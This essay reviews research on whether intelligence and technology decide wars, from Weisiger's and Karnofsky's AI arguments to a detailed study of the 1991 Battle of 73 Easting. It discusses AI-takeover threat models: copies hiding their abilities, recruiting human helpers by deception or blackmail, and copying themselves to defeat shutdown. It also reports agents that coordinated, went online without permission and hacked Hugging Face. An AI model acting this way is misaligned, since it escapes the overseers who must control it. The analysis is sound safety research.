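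Ben Connable's book *Ground Combat* (2025) examines whether battle has changed as much as proponents of a revolution claim. In War on the Rocks, Connable describes a database of 45 battles from the Second World War to 2002 and 423 battles and skirmishes from 2003 to the end of 2022. According to a review by the Modern War Institute at West Point, he finds that ground combat has evolved unevenly, without a revolution, and that friction, terrain and human will still shape it. Biddle reached a similar conclusion about Ukraine in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023). Connable's finding would be stronger with more early battles for comparison. His data also stop in 2022, before drones and AI had spread as widely through armies as they have now.

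Together, the studies make a good case that an army's methods strongly affect its results, and a weaker case that skilled armies can ignore changes in technology. All of them concern fighting between humans, and nobody has data on a battle in which one side was far more intelligent than the other.

### Can an AI outguess a careful opponent?

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a similar case in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He expects a state with artificial general intelligence to make better and faster decisions than its enemies, but he thinks both advantages are easy to overstate.

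Better decisions have limited value in war because opponents learn to be unpredictable. One way to do this is to use what game theorists call a "mixed strategy", which means choosing between options at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and a defender has one reserve. An attack always succeeds where the reserve is absent, and one time in five where it is present. If the defender always put the reserve in the north, a clever attacker would notice, go south and win every time. But if the defender tosses a coin, the attacker's chance of success is ½ × 100% + ½ × 20% = 60% whichever side it chooses. A superintelligent attacker would do no better than a beginner, because a fair coin has no pattern to find.

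Weisiger concludes that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant portion of the time. In the example it loses 40 per cent of the time, but that figure depends on the payoffs. If the attacker had enough force to succeed nine times in ten against the reserve, it would still succeed 95 per cent of the time against a defender who flipped a coin. Randomising prevents the enemy from outguessing the defender, but it doesn't make up for having a weaker force.

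Randomising also works only while the result of the toss stays secret. An attacker that can watch the reserve move north after the coin has landed will attack in the south and win every time. Randomising protects against prediction but not against sensing, so the defender also needs concealment. The defender must also know the attacker's options. If there is a third way in that the defender hasn't thought of, no way of dividing the reserve between north and south will cover it.

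Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, and sent their armour through the Ardennes while the Allies were moving troops into the Low Countries. But if French and British generals had worked out the plan sooner and diverted those troops, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. Weisiger says an AI might have identified the best available gamble, but it would still have been a gamble. That seems right about a single battle, but a system that reliably found slightly better gambles than its opponents would do well over a long war, provided it could survive the ones it lost.

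James Fearon makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues. He is responding to the fear that an AI could plan a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear forces at once. Fearon argues that the defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep systems off networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb, and that the attacker could never test the plan in the real world beforehand. The inability to test is a separate problem from having to guess. Intelligence can improve a plan, but some errors appear only when the plan is tried, and the attacker could not try this one without starting the war.

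### The cost of the best plan

Weisiger's next argument resembles Biddle's account of the modern system. When defenders disperse under cover, combine their arms and give up ground to gain time, an AI system that could simulate the whole battlefield might find the route through with the fewest losses, but "the cheapest route would still be far from free". If every route crosses ground that the enemy can fire on, even the best plan loses a lot of people or machines.

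Countermeasures and losses also limit what an AI system can gain from speed. Weisiger accepts that drone swarms working at superhuman speed could overwhelm a local defence, or that constant surveillance might leave almost nothing on the battlefield hidden, and that the usual obstacles to attack might then no longer apply. But whichever weapon gives one side a large advantage becomes the obvious one for the other to counter. In Ukraine, for example, the growing use of drones has led both armies to invest in jamming equipment and plain netting. Firepower between well-equipped armies is also so heavy that no system would survive for long, so however fast a force built around AI made decisions, it could keep attacking only as fast as factories and supply lines replaced the machines it lost.

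Weisiger adds that winning battles doesn't always bring control. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not impose the form of government it wanted. He doubts that any message, however well worded, could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, and he expects that people who suspected a message was AI propaganda would resist harder. These points concern the last step from observation to control, which is keeping what one has gained. Those who believe in superior information say little about that step.

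Weisiger concedes that the gap between armies that have absorbed AI and those that have not would grow further, as Biddle's theory would also predict. He expects smaller gains against an advanced army without such a system, partly because weaker AI will already provide much of the benefit of speed. He also thinks that well-supplied defensive positions using advanced AI would become even harder to take. This is reassuring for a state facing another state, but it helps against an AI takeover only if the AI in those positions stays on the defenders' side.

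### Where the comparison with armies breaks down

Weisiger writes about a state that uses a powerful AI system against other states, often ones with comparable armies. An AI acting on its own would have no army, which would make the obstacles he describes worse, but it might also be far more intelligent than any general staff.

People who worry about takeover mostly stress that intelligence. They say that such a system would not attack a prepared defence, but would look for moves outside the modern system. Fearon's chapter describes some possible moves. He doubts that AI will overturn nuclear deterrence, and thinks the greater danger is that it could help individuals and small groups to make biological, chemical and radiological weapons, or to run campaigns of mass subversion that break down trust within a society. Cover and dispersion, which protect soldiers from shellfire, were never meant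 to protect a city from an epidemic or a government from its own advisers.

This reply shows that Biddle's theory doesn't rule out a takeover, but not that a takeover would work. Epidemics and subversion meet their own forms of resistance, because people will isolate themselves and look for treatments, and may be suspicious of attempts to persuade them. Moves that no human has yet imagined are a reason to be less confident in any forecast, including an optimistic one, because no one can estimate what they would require.

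Biddle's theory is also less reassuring than it first appears, because it says that skill beats equipment but not that humans will always be the more skilled side. Many armies fail at the modern system because it requires thousands of people to act independently, coordinate closely and trust one another. Copies of a single AI system might find this easier. They could share plans instantly, would have no reason to stage a coup if they really had the same goals, and might keep fighting after losing 14 per cent of their machines. If force employment decides battles, an AI system that was very good at it would be dangerous once it had forces to command. This position then differs from the previous one partly over where the skill comes from. Human armies build it through years of training, and nobody knows how much of it an AI could work out from records and simulations.

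### Intelligence and power

An AI system without a force would first have to get one, and the writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that intelligence is a poor predictor of who would succeed. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), Patel recalls defining intelligence, when asked, as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realised that he had unintentionally defined intelligence as power, and that his definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

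The mistake matters because it can settle the argument about takeover before anyone asks how a takeover would happen. A superintelligence wins by definition if the word means being better than everyone at achieving goals. If the word means being better than everyone at abstract reasoning, science and programming, the claim that a superintelligence would win is a prediction that could be false. Patel thinks people often shift from the second meaning to the first.

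Patel himself thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the legitimacy of the government that gives the office its authority, while physicists do not run the world despite their intelligence. Patel doesn't deny that an AI could seek power, or that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives. He argues that developers currently make AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at these tasks is only loosely related to gaining power.

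Readers of the essay replied that intelligence can be a strong input to power without being the only one. One asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president, and suggested that charisma, risk tolerance and a desire for power matter too. The objection is fair, because the people who compete for high office differ fairly little in intelligence compared with the gap between a person and a chimpanzee, or perhaps between a person and a superintelligence. When a quality varies little among competitors, other things decide who wins, and its correlation with success will look weak even if a much larger difference would be overwhelming. So the fact that physicists don't rule us is weak evidence about how powerful a system far outside the human range would be.

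In a longer reply on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Patel's essay, a commenter objects that human talents are divided among different people. A great physicist may be hopeless with people, and a politician with enormous authority may have little idea how physics could help them use it. An AI trained on the right data could combine both kinds of understanding and run as thousands of cooperating copies. This answers Patel's point about how developers train AI today, since they could change what they train it on. It answers the point about authority less well. Understanding how people come to trust a leader could help an AI seek their trust, but they would still have to give it, and they may be warier of an AI than of a human politician with the same skills.

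Patel thinks intelligence gives power to groups more than to individuals. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. Citing the economist Garett Jones, Patel notes that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly related to how well it does, because smarter societies save and cooperate more. He therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary business, rather than a single AI to outthink the world. Readers pointed out that this is hardly reassuring, because AI systems can communicate more easily with one another than with people, and a single system that can copy itself and transfer its memories is already a group.

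In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They argue that more capability need not bring more power. A system's power depends on what people connect it to and permit it to do. The same model has very little power if it can only answer questions, and a great deal if it can move money, run a factory or give orders to drones. People can therefore limit the danger by restricting the system's access and requiring human approval for important actions, without first limiting its capability.

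The weak point in this argument is that a capable system can gain access through the hacking and persuasion on Bostrom's list. More often, its owners may simply give it access, because a capable system is useful and they have strong commercial reasons to connect it to more things.

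## The case that power would come from numbers and from what people hand over

The remaining view is that AI systems could take control without winning a battle, whereas both positions so far involve one side outfighting the other.

### A population of copies

In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky sets superintelligence aside and imagines an AI that can do only what a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first such system already has the hardware to run many copies. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces,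 reserves included, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and look for ways to run more copies on the machines they had.

The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are a forecast for about 2036, and present hardware gives smaller numbers. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2025, estimates that GPT-5 produced roughly 19 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day, so by that measure GPT-5 was doing the work of 80 million people. But on a set of software tasks, GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens for each day of human work, which reduces the figure to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval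 from 400,000 to 300 million, counting only tasks that AI could already do.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, more than four times as much as a year earlier. About half of that, or 870,000 chips, ran models for users, compared with the 480,000 assumed in the October estimate. Scaling up that estimate in proportion gives about 13 million workers, and another fourfold increase in capacity during 2026 would raise the number to about 50 million. That is a sixth of Karnofsky's figure, ten years before his date, though newer models may use more computation for each task. Five leading developers together had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025.

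Other estimates are in the same wide range. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer's hardware could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if AI reached their level at today's running costs. Such companies now employ thousands. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) estimates that there will be between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of digital minds by 2030, assuming they use only 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the available computing power.

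The numbers are plausible, but a large population isn't powerful unless it acts together, which the world's five billion working-age humans don't do. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident that suggests copies of one model might. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This is good evidence that agents from one developer can organise themselves around a narrow task. But Karnofsky's argument also has to cover AI systems with different owners, which critics say would balance one another. He replies that only the totals on each side matter if the systems coordinate against humans, but no incident has yet shown rival companies' systems doing so.

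### Handing over authority

Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because doing so is profitable. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, explain why this could matter most in an army. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. Drones and robots that follow every order would remove this check, so a ruler could hold power with far fewer supporters. Somebody else could also take control of the whole force at once by hacking it, or by adding a back door or secret instructions while it was being built.

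MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly discuss people who seize power with the help of AI. But the same automated army would be just as useful to an AI with aims of its own. The AI wouldn't have to defeat human soldiers, because the state would already have replaced them.

Governments might build such a force because their rivals were building one. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, apply the idea of gradual disempowerment to armed forces. In an arms race, commanders choosing between a human crew and a faster, possibly cheaper AI system will tend to choose the AI, and a government that holds back may look irresponsible. Each decision is reasonable for the person who makes it, but as the systems take on more, operations become too complicated for people to oversee meaningfully.

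So far, military AI mostly sorts information and makes recommendations. According to Fujimoto and Benz, defence contractors already sell command software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and suggests to soldiers how to find and strike a target. The US Defense Department's plan for linking its forces, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information so that commanders can decide faster, and one part of the plan connects it to the nuclear command system. AI also helped to choose targets in the 2026 war on Iran.

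Formal authority can overstate how much people actually decide, though. An officer who has to approve 1,000 proposed targets in 24 hours has less than 90 seconds for each and will probably trust the list. Fujimoto and Benz say researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment and ways to detect it, so nobody can say with much confidence how much real authority has moved to AI systems.

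The evidence from AI companies is better, and Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for its own work. AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Software is unusually easy to delegate because programmers can test it quickly and undo mistakes, so people may delegate other work more slowly. But the figures do show that a firm under competitive pressure will hand over a great deal within two years, even if it warns about the risks.

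### Why a fight might break out

A gradual handover could turn violent if people tried to stop it halfway. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein studies this with a standard model from political science. War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational opponents should prefer a deal, and Goldstein uses the model to look for reasons they would fail to reach one.

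Suppose an AI and humanity are bargaining over resources worth 1. If they fight, the AI wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything except the fraction d that the war destroys. The AI expects to get p(1 − d) from fighting, and people expect (1 − p)(1 − d). With even odds and a war that destroys a fifth of the resources, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so both prefer any peaceful deal that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6. The range of deals that both sides prefer to war has width d whatever the odds, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement.

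The range disappears if the two sides disagree enough about who would win. An AI that rates its chances at 80 per cent won't accept less than 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. People who give it a 30 per cent chance won't accept less than 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. These minimums add up to 1.2, and there is only 1 to share.

Goldstein thinks disagreements like this are especially likely between humans and AI. Scores on multiple-choice tests don't translate into odds of victory, there has never been a war between humans and AI to learn from, and many people may assume that AI will always be docile. Both sides also have a reason to bluff.

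An information advantage could cause a war that both sides would have avoided if people had known what they were facing. An AI that has concealed its abilities knows that its chances of winning are better than people think, but it may be unable to prove this without losing the advantage. For example, if it revealed a flaw that let it into a military network, people would fix the flaw.

Two sides that agree about their odds of winning may still fight if those odds are about to change. Suppose the AI would have a 10 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 95 per cent chance next year. There is a new pot to divide each year, and whoever wins a war this year gets four-fifths of both pots. If people attack now, they can expect 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44 pots. If they wait, the AI can insist next year on at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, leaving them no more than 0.24. Even if the AI gave them all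 of this year's pot, they would get only 1.24 in total, so they do better by attacking. The AI could promise them a larger share next year, but nobody could enforce the promise.

These invented odds are deliberately extreme, because a smaller shift often leaves room for a deal. Goldstein cites James Fearon, who argues that rational opponents may be able to keep bargaining while power shifts steadily. The danger comes from sudden jumps, so Goldstein worries about AI systems that improve unpredictably or redesign themselves. Some deals would also shift the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off-switch, for example, would be in a weaker position the next time it bargained.

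By the same reasoning, an AI whose position is improving has good reason to wait, since each year people build more copies and connect them to more things. People have reason to act early, but only if they can see the change coming. An AI that hides its abilities could therefore delay a war, although hiding them could also start one by mistake. By the time people noticed, the AI might have little to fear. Goldstein accepts that the model stops being useful at that point, because a side that is vastly stronger loses almost nothing by fighting.

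Goldstein also expects such a war to be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose. An AI may have no cities, and the data centres it runs on may be inside human cities.

### Robots and human helpers

An AI that escaped human control would still need somebody to repair its machines and keep the electricity on. Robots can't yet do this in useful numbers. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough figures, manufacturers in early 2025 made perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year, and the best cost about $100,000 each. A robot can work about five times as long as a person because it can run nearly all day and night. Even if these robots had all been as capable as people, a year's production would have replaced only about 50,000 of the world's industrial workers, who make up about a quarter of its workforce.

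MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robot production to grow rapidly once robots are good enough. A robot that could replace a worker paid $50,000 a year would do $250,000 worth of work a year. With perhaps $25,000 in running costs, it would pay for itself in less than six months, and investors would rush to build more. If prices fell by a fifth with each doubling of total production, as they have for solar panels, robots would be about 97 per cent cheaper by the time factories were making a billion a year. But this calculation assumes a robot that can already do the worker's job, and doesn't estimate when engineers will be able to build one. New high-tech factories also take one to three years to build, though Tesla finished one in Shanghai in ten months.

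Until then, an AI would depend on people. Karnofsky suggests it could recruit them through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of better treatment after it won. These recruits could rent buildings and servers in their own names, which would make the operation look like an ordinary business.

Experiments on persuasion suggest how well this might work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on an analysis of 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The AI moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary recruits did, and 5.6 points further than the top performers in a persuasion tournament. It also beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, although they included four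 world champions and had chosen and researched the issues in advance. Many of the debaters then spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. In a separate test, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters vanished when the researchers held it to human length and speed, about 50 words every minute and a half. Normally it produced almost 300 words in under a second. So its advantage came mainly from supplying more information faster, and there was no sign that it understood people better than the debaters did. That is some evidence, at least for the models of 2026, against the idea that a superior mind can find hidden psychological weaknesses to exploit. The finding is less reassuring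 in practice, because an AI trying to recruit people would have no reason to slow down.

Changing people's opinions is also easier than getting them to do something. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this on 14,779 people in the UK. A chat of about seven minutes raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Those are large effects, but they came mostly from people who already sympathised with the cause, and signing took little effort. When participants could raise money by clicking a screen up to 100 times, those who had talked to the AI about the cause averaged only 2.3 more clicks than those who hadn't.

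The effects on voting are modest too. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports an experiment on more than 2,000 people in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. That was around four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in earlier elections. But most of these studies paid people for their attention, which is hard to get. Hedrih's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (2026) describes an estimate that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which still scale better. Warnings also seem to help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which a general warning before the conversation gave people some protection.

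Nobody in these studies was asked to commit a crime or betray their country, so we can't infer from them how many people would. An AI might need only a few. If one person in a million would knowingly help, an AI that talked to ten million people would find about ten, although a search on that scale would also alert a lot of people who refused. Many helpers wouldn't have to know what they were helping with. Companies rent out servers to customers they never meet, so an AI with money could buy a good deal of help without persuading anyone.

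### Taking authority back

People can usually take back what they delegate. A carmaker can recall a faulty model, and the owner of a data centre can turn off the power. Karnofsky accepts that this would make it harder for an AI to gain control, but thinks that a large population of copies would find a way round it. The copies could appear to be doing the company's work while using its servers for their own plans, or move to premises that human allies had rented for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly suggest that an AI could behave well until it had copied itself and compromised the systems for shutting it down. Both replies depend on nobody noticing in time, so they are more convincing for a company that lets AI check other AI than for one whose staff still inspect the machines.

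Dependence on AI could be a problem even if everybody knew where the copies were. Chan and colleagues warn that developers who leave research to AI may lose the expertise they need to find and fix its faults. Fujimoto and Benz describe a system that monitors hospital reports and waste water for signs of an epidemic. If a country let its own experts go because the system worked well, turning it off would leave nobody monitoring. The rivalry that led states and firms to delegate would also discourage them from stopping. An army that gave up its AI while its enemy kept using one would immediately be weaker, and a company that gave up its AI while its competitors kept theirs would lose customers.

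This reply shows that withdrawing authority from an AI could be disruptive, but it would still be possible. A government would probably accept a slower army or a recession if it were certain its AI was about to turn on it, but it may not be certain. Taking authority back causes little disruption at first, when there is little sign of danger, and more as the economy and the armed forces come to rely on the systems. The disruption may be very large by the time the evidence is clear, and an AI that hides its abilities can delay that evidence further.

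The outcome depends partly on whether people in the chain of command can still disagree with the machine. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to notify his superiors, but he distrusted the system and declared a false alarm. He was right, because the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Petrov could overrule the system because its warnings went to a person, and because he knew enough to doubt them. A successor who had spent years approving whatever the computer recommended might never think to overrule it.

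## What made the 1991 Gulf War so one-sided

People who think superior information wins wars often cite the 1991 Gulf War, as Aschenbrenner does. Their claim is easier to check for this war than for most, because analysts reconstructed one of its tank battles in great detail and then simulated it on a computer, varying the equipment used and the mistakes made.

### A victory with very few losses

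Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. A US-led Coalition assembled an army in Saudi Arabia, began bombing in January 1991 and attacked on the ground on 24 February. Iraq had placed 26 divisions of conscript infantry along the border, better army divisions behind them, and eight divisions of the Republican Guard, its elite force, further back. The conscripts offered little resistance and surrendered in large numbers. Two Coalition corps drove round the western end of the Iraqi line. On 26 February one of them, the US VII Corps, ran into Guard and army divisions that were trying to keep the Iraqi line of retreat open, and these troops fought back. In all, the corps destroyed as many as 1,350 Iraqi tanks and lost no more than 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire.

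The Coalition lost far fewer people than forecast. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) counts 240 deaths among 795,000 Coalition troops, or fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in 1967 was more than ten times as high, and Germany's in Poland and France in 1939–40 was more than twenty times as high. The best published prewar forecast of Coalition casualties was about three times too high. Most were more than ten times too high, and some official projections were reportedly more than 200 times too high.

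Biddle finds that the usual explanations don't fit what happened. He argues that bombing had not wrecked the Iraqi army before the ground fighting, since about 2,000 tanks survived, and at least 600 of them, with another 600 armoured vehicles, belonged to units that fought back. (The entire German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944.) He also argues that the US Army's newest tank, the M1A1, did not make the difference, since the US Marines mostly drove tanks designed in the 1960s and lost fewer tanks than the Army did.

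The sweep round the flank does not explain the low losses either, because the main battles against the Guard were frontal attacks from the direction the Iraqis expected. Numbers don't explain them, because at Medina Ridge an American brigade attacked an Iraqi brigade of roughly equal size in prepared positions and destroyed its armour in 40 minutes without an American casualty. The remaining explanation is the difference in skill, which was large, but Biddle doubts that it was larger than in 1967, or when the British fought the Italians in North Africa in 1941. This is the weakest step in the argument, because nobody has a good measure of how skilled those armies were.

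His own explanation combines two of these causes. The Iraqis made mistakes that would have hurt any army, and the Coalition's new weapons made those mistakes far more damaging than they would have been in earlier wars.

### The Battle of 73 Easting

Biddle's main example is the Battle of 73 Easting, named after a map line in nearly featureless desert. On the afternoon of 26 February, in a sandstorm, the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment was scouting ahead of VII Corps when it met a brigade of the Guard's Tawakalna division. Captain H.R. McMaster, who later wrote *Crack in the Foundation*, commanded the leading troop of nine M1 tanks and twelve Bradleys, which are lighter armoured vehicles. In about 40 minutes his troop hit 37 Iraqi T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles. Two neighbouring troops joined in, and together they destroyed 113 armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley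 and killed one American, and the Americans probably destroyed a second vehicle of their own by mistake.

The Iraqis had prepared their positions badly. Western armies dig their tanks into the ground and hide the soil they remove, but the Republican Guard had piled sand around its tanks on the surface. Loose sand barely slows a modern tank round, and American crews reported seeing rounds go through the sand, through the vehicle behind it and off into the distance. The piles were also the only distinctive feature on flat ground, so attackers could see where to aim from thousands of metres away. The Guard had laid no systematic minefields, although it had occupied the position for some time.

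The brigade also had no warning. It had set up observation posts well forward, but the Americans evidently destroyed them before any could send a message, even the single word by radio that would have been enough. Commanders can also agree in advance to treat a missed check-in as an alarm, but nobody on the Iraqi side reacted to the silence.

Weeks of bombing made the surprise worse. Iraqi crews had learned that aircraft aimed at vehicles, so they kept few men in them and ran for shelters when explosions began. When the American tanks opened fire, many crews took it for another air raid and left the vehicles they needed to fight back. A captured lieutenant said he first realised he was under attack when the turret of the next tank blew off. In one troop's sector, 18 minutes passed before the Americans saw any return fire.

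Artillery hardly helped the defenders, because they could not adjust it onto moving targets or concentrate it on places the Americans were passing. After dark the Guard counterattacked with little artillery support, no scouting and no smoke to hide its advance. The Americans, by contrast, had kept a tight formation through the sandstorm over unfamiliar ground. They hit with 182 of their 215 shots, at ranges of up to 2,000 metres.

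### Refighting the battle

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US government, joined the Army and a Pentagon research agency in reconstructing the battle from records, interviews and surveys of the ground. Analysts then refought it in Janus, an Army combat simulation that represents each weapon separately and includes an element of chance. Biddle reports runs that vary two Iraqi errors (badly prepared positions and lack of warning) and two American advantages (air supremacy and thermal sights, which detect heat and so can find a tank through dust or darkness). Another run spreads out the American formation. In the real battle, the attackers had 68 armoured vehicles.

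| Iraqi defence | US attack | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Both errors, as in the real battle | As in the real battle | 2 |
| Both errors corrected | As in the real battle | Almost 50 |
| Positions corrected, no warning | As in the real battle | 5 |
| Warning corrected, poor positions | As in the real battle | About 2 |
| Warning corrected, poor positions | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Both errors | No thermal sights | 16 |
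| Both errors | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| Both errors | Strung-out formation | More than 25 |

With both errors corrected, Iraqi losses also fell, from 86 vehicles to about 30. Much of the change comes from how a tank uses a properly dug position, which is a ramp. The tank waits at the bottom, entirely below ground, with only the commander looking out. When he sees a target, the tank drives up until its gun clears the edge. In the sandstorm, thermal sights let the Americans see more than 1,600 metres further than the Iraqis, but the sights couldn't detect the Iraqi tanks while they were below ground. By the time the tanks came up to fire, the Americans were close enough for both sides to see each other.

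The results in the table make sense if each American advantage depended on a particular Iraqi mistake. Thermal sights helped only when Iraqi tanks were exposed, and air supremacy helped only when Iraqi crews were surprised outside their vehicles. When the Americans had at least one of these advantages along with the matching mistake, and kept their formation, they lost between 2 and 16 vehicles. When they had neither combination, they lost between 39 and 50. This explains why warning the Iraqis made almost no difference when the Americans had thermal sights, but more than doubled American losses when they did not.

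Technology did not guarantee a victory with few losses. The same American crews with the same tanks, sights and aircraft lost 2 vehicles against one defence and almost 50 against another. Even against a clumsy enemy, a strung-out advance, typical of poorly trained units, raised losses to more than 25, because the attackers arrived a few at a time and could not destroy enough Iraqi tanks before the surviving crews could see them.

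In the simulations, the better the attacker's technology was, the closer to faultless the defence had to be. When the Iraqis corrected only one of their two errors, the Americans still annihilated them and lost two to five vehicles. The Iraqis could make both errors and still destroy 40 vehicles if the attacker had neither thermal sights nor air supremacy.

The Diplomat concludes from the war that human skill will matter more as armies adopt AI and autonomous weapons. That follows only while people can still reach the level of skill needed to withstand the attacker's technology. If that level keeps rising as the technology improves, it could exceed what any human army can manage, and an AI system able to look for mistakes along a whole front at once might bring that point closer. Past that point, even skilled defenders would lose to better technology. Simulations of 1991 equipment cannot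 show how far away it is.

### How much one simulated battle can show

In Janus, every crew performs at an American level unless the analysts add a mistake. Even in the base case, the simulated Iraqis aimed, coordinated their fire and maintained their vehicles as well as Americans, unlike the real ones. With both tested errors corrected, the "error-free" defenders were in effect an American-quality unit with Iraqi equipment. Biddle says the Guard would have needed sweeping reforms to come near this standard, so the run with almost 50 losses does not show what Iraq could have achieved by fixing only those two faults.

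This makes the finding about small errors stronger. A unit with American-level gunnery and one serious fault still lost nearly everything.

However, Biddle's main result is sensitive to an apparently minor assumption about how the Iraqi tanks would dig in. The Army ran its own simulations with better-prepared Iraqi positions, and the results were much closer to those of his runs that corrected only one error. Biddle explains that the Army's version left the turrets permanently above ground, while his let the tanks hide completely until they had a target. That explanation is reasonable, because a thermal sight can pick out an exposed turret. But it means that this assumption determined whether the simulated battle was a massacre or a fight with heavy losses for the attackers.

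The simulated forces also kept to the positions and routes of the real battle. McMaster told the researchers that he would have planned his advance the same way with or without the changes, but a commander losing most of his vehicles would probably have changed the plan. He might have pulled back and called for artillery, or waited for the heavier divisions behind him. A real regiment would therefore probably have lost fewer than the simulation's figure of almost 50.

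The base case came close to the real battle, with an average of two vehicles lost instead of one. That is reassuring, but it is only one match, and the other runs describe battles that never took place. The National Training Center in California's Mojave Desert provides some independent support. US units with M1A1 tanks have fought hundreds of mock battles there against a skilled opposing force that simulates T-72s, and the opposing force almost always wins. However, it is based there and knows the ground much better than the visiting units, which may explain some of its success.

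None of Biddle's published runs sets a faultless defence against attackers without thermal sights, so they cannot show how much the sights would have helped against skilled opponents. They also do not test his suggestion that new weapons change little between equally skilled armies. The runs are good evidence for how the mistakes and the technology worked together, but much weaker evidence for any particular number of losses.

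### Whether the Iraqis fought

None of this matters much if the Iraqi army did not intend to fight. Mueller (1995) argues in *The Perfect Enemy* that Iraqi morale had largely collapsed before the bombing began, and that the collapse and bad leadership decided the war. Many soldiers had gone home on leave and never returned. Others expected Saddam Hussein to withdraw from Kuwait at the last moment, and planned to sit out the bombing and surrender.

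US intelligence put Iraqi strength in and around Kuwait at 545,000 when the war began, but Mueller concludes that there may have been fewer than 200,000. He adds up the people who must have been there, including 86,743 prisoners, perhaps 100,000 who escaped, a few defectors and the dead. He also thinks that only a few thousand Iraqi soldiers died. Of the 63,948 prisoners in American hands, only five died of combat injuries, and judging by the number who needed medical care, no more than about 1,500 of all the prisoners had battle wounds. If tens of thousands of soldiers had died, there should have been many more wounded.

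Iraqi defenders also killed few Americans directly. Of 146 American battle deaths, unexploded munitions caused 29, a missile strike on a barracks caused 28, and friendly fire caused at least 35. Iraqi defenders therefore directly killed at most 54, or about one in every 10,000 Americans in the theatre.

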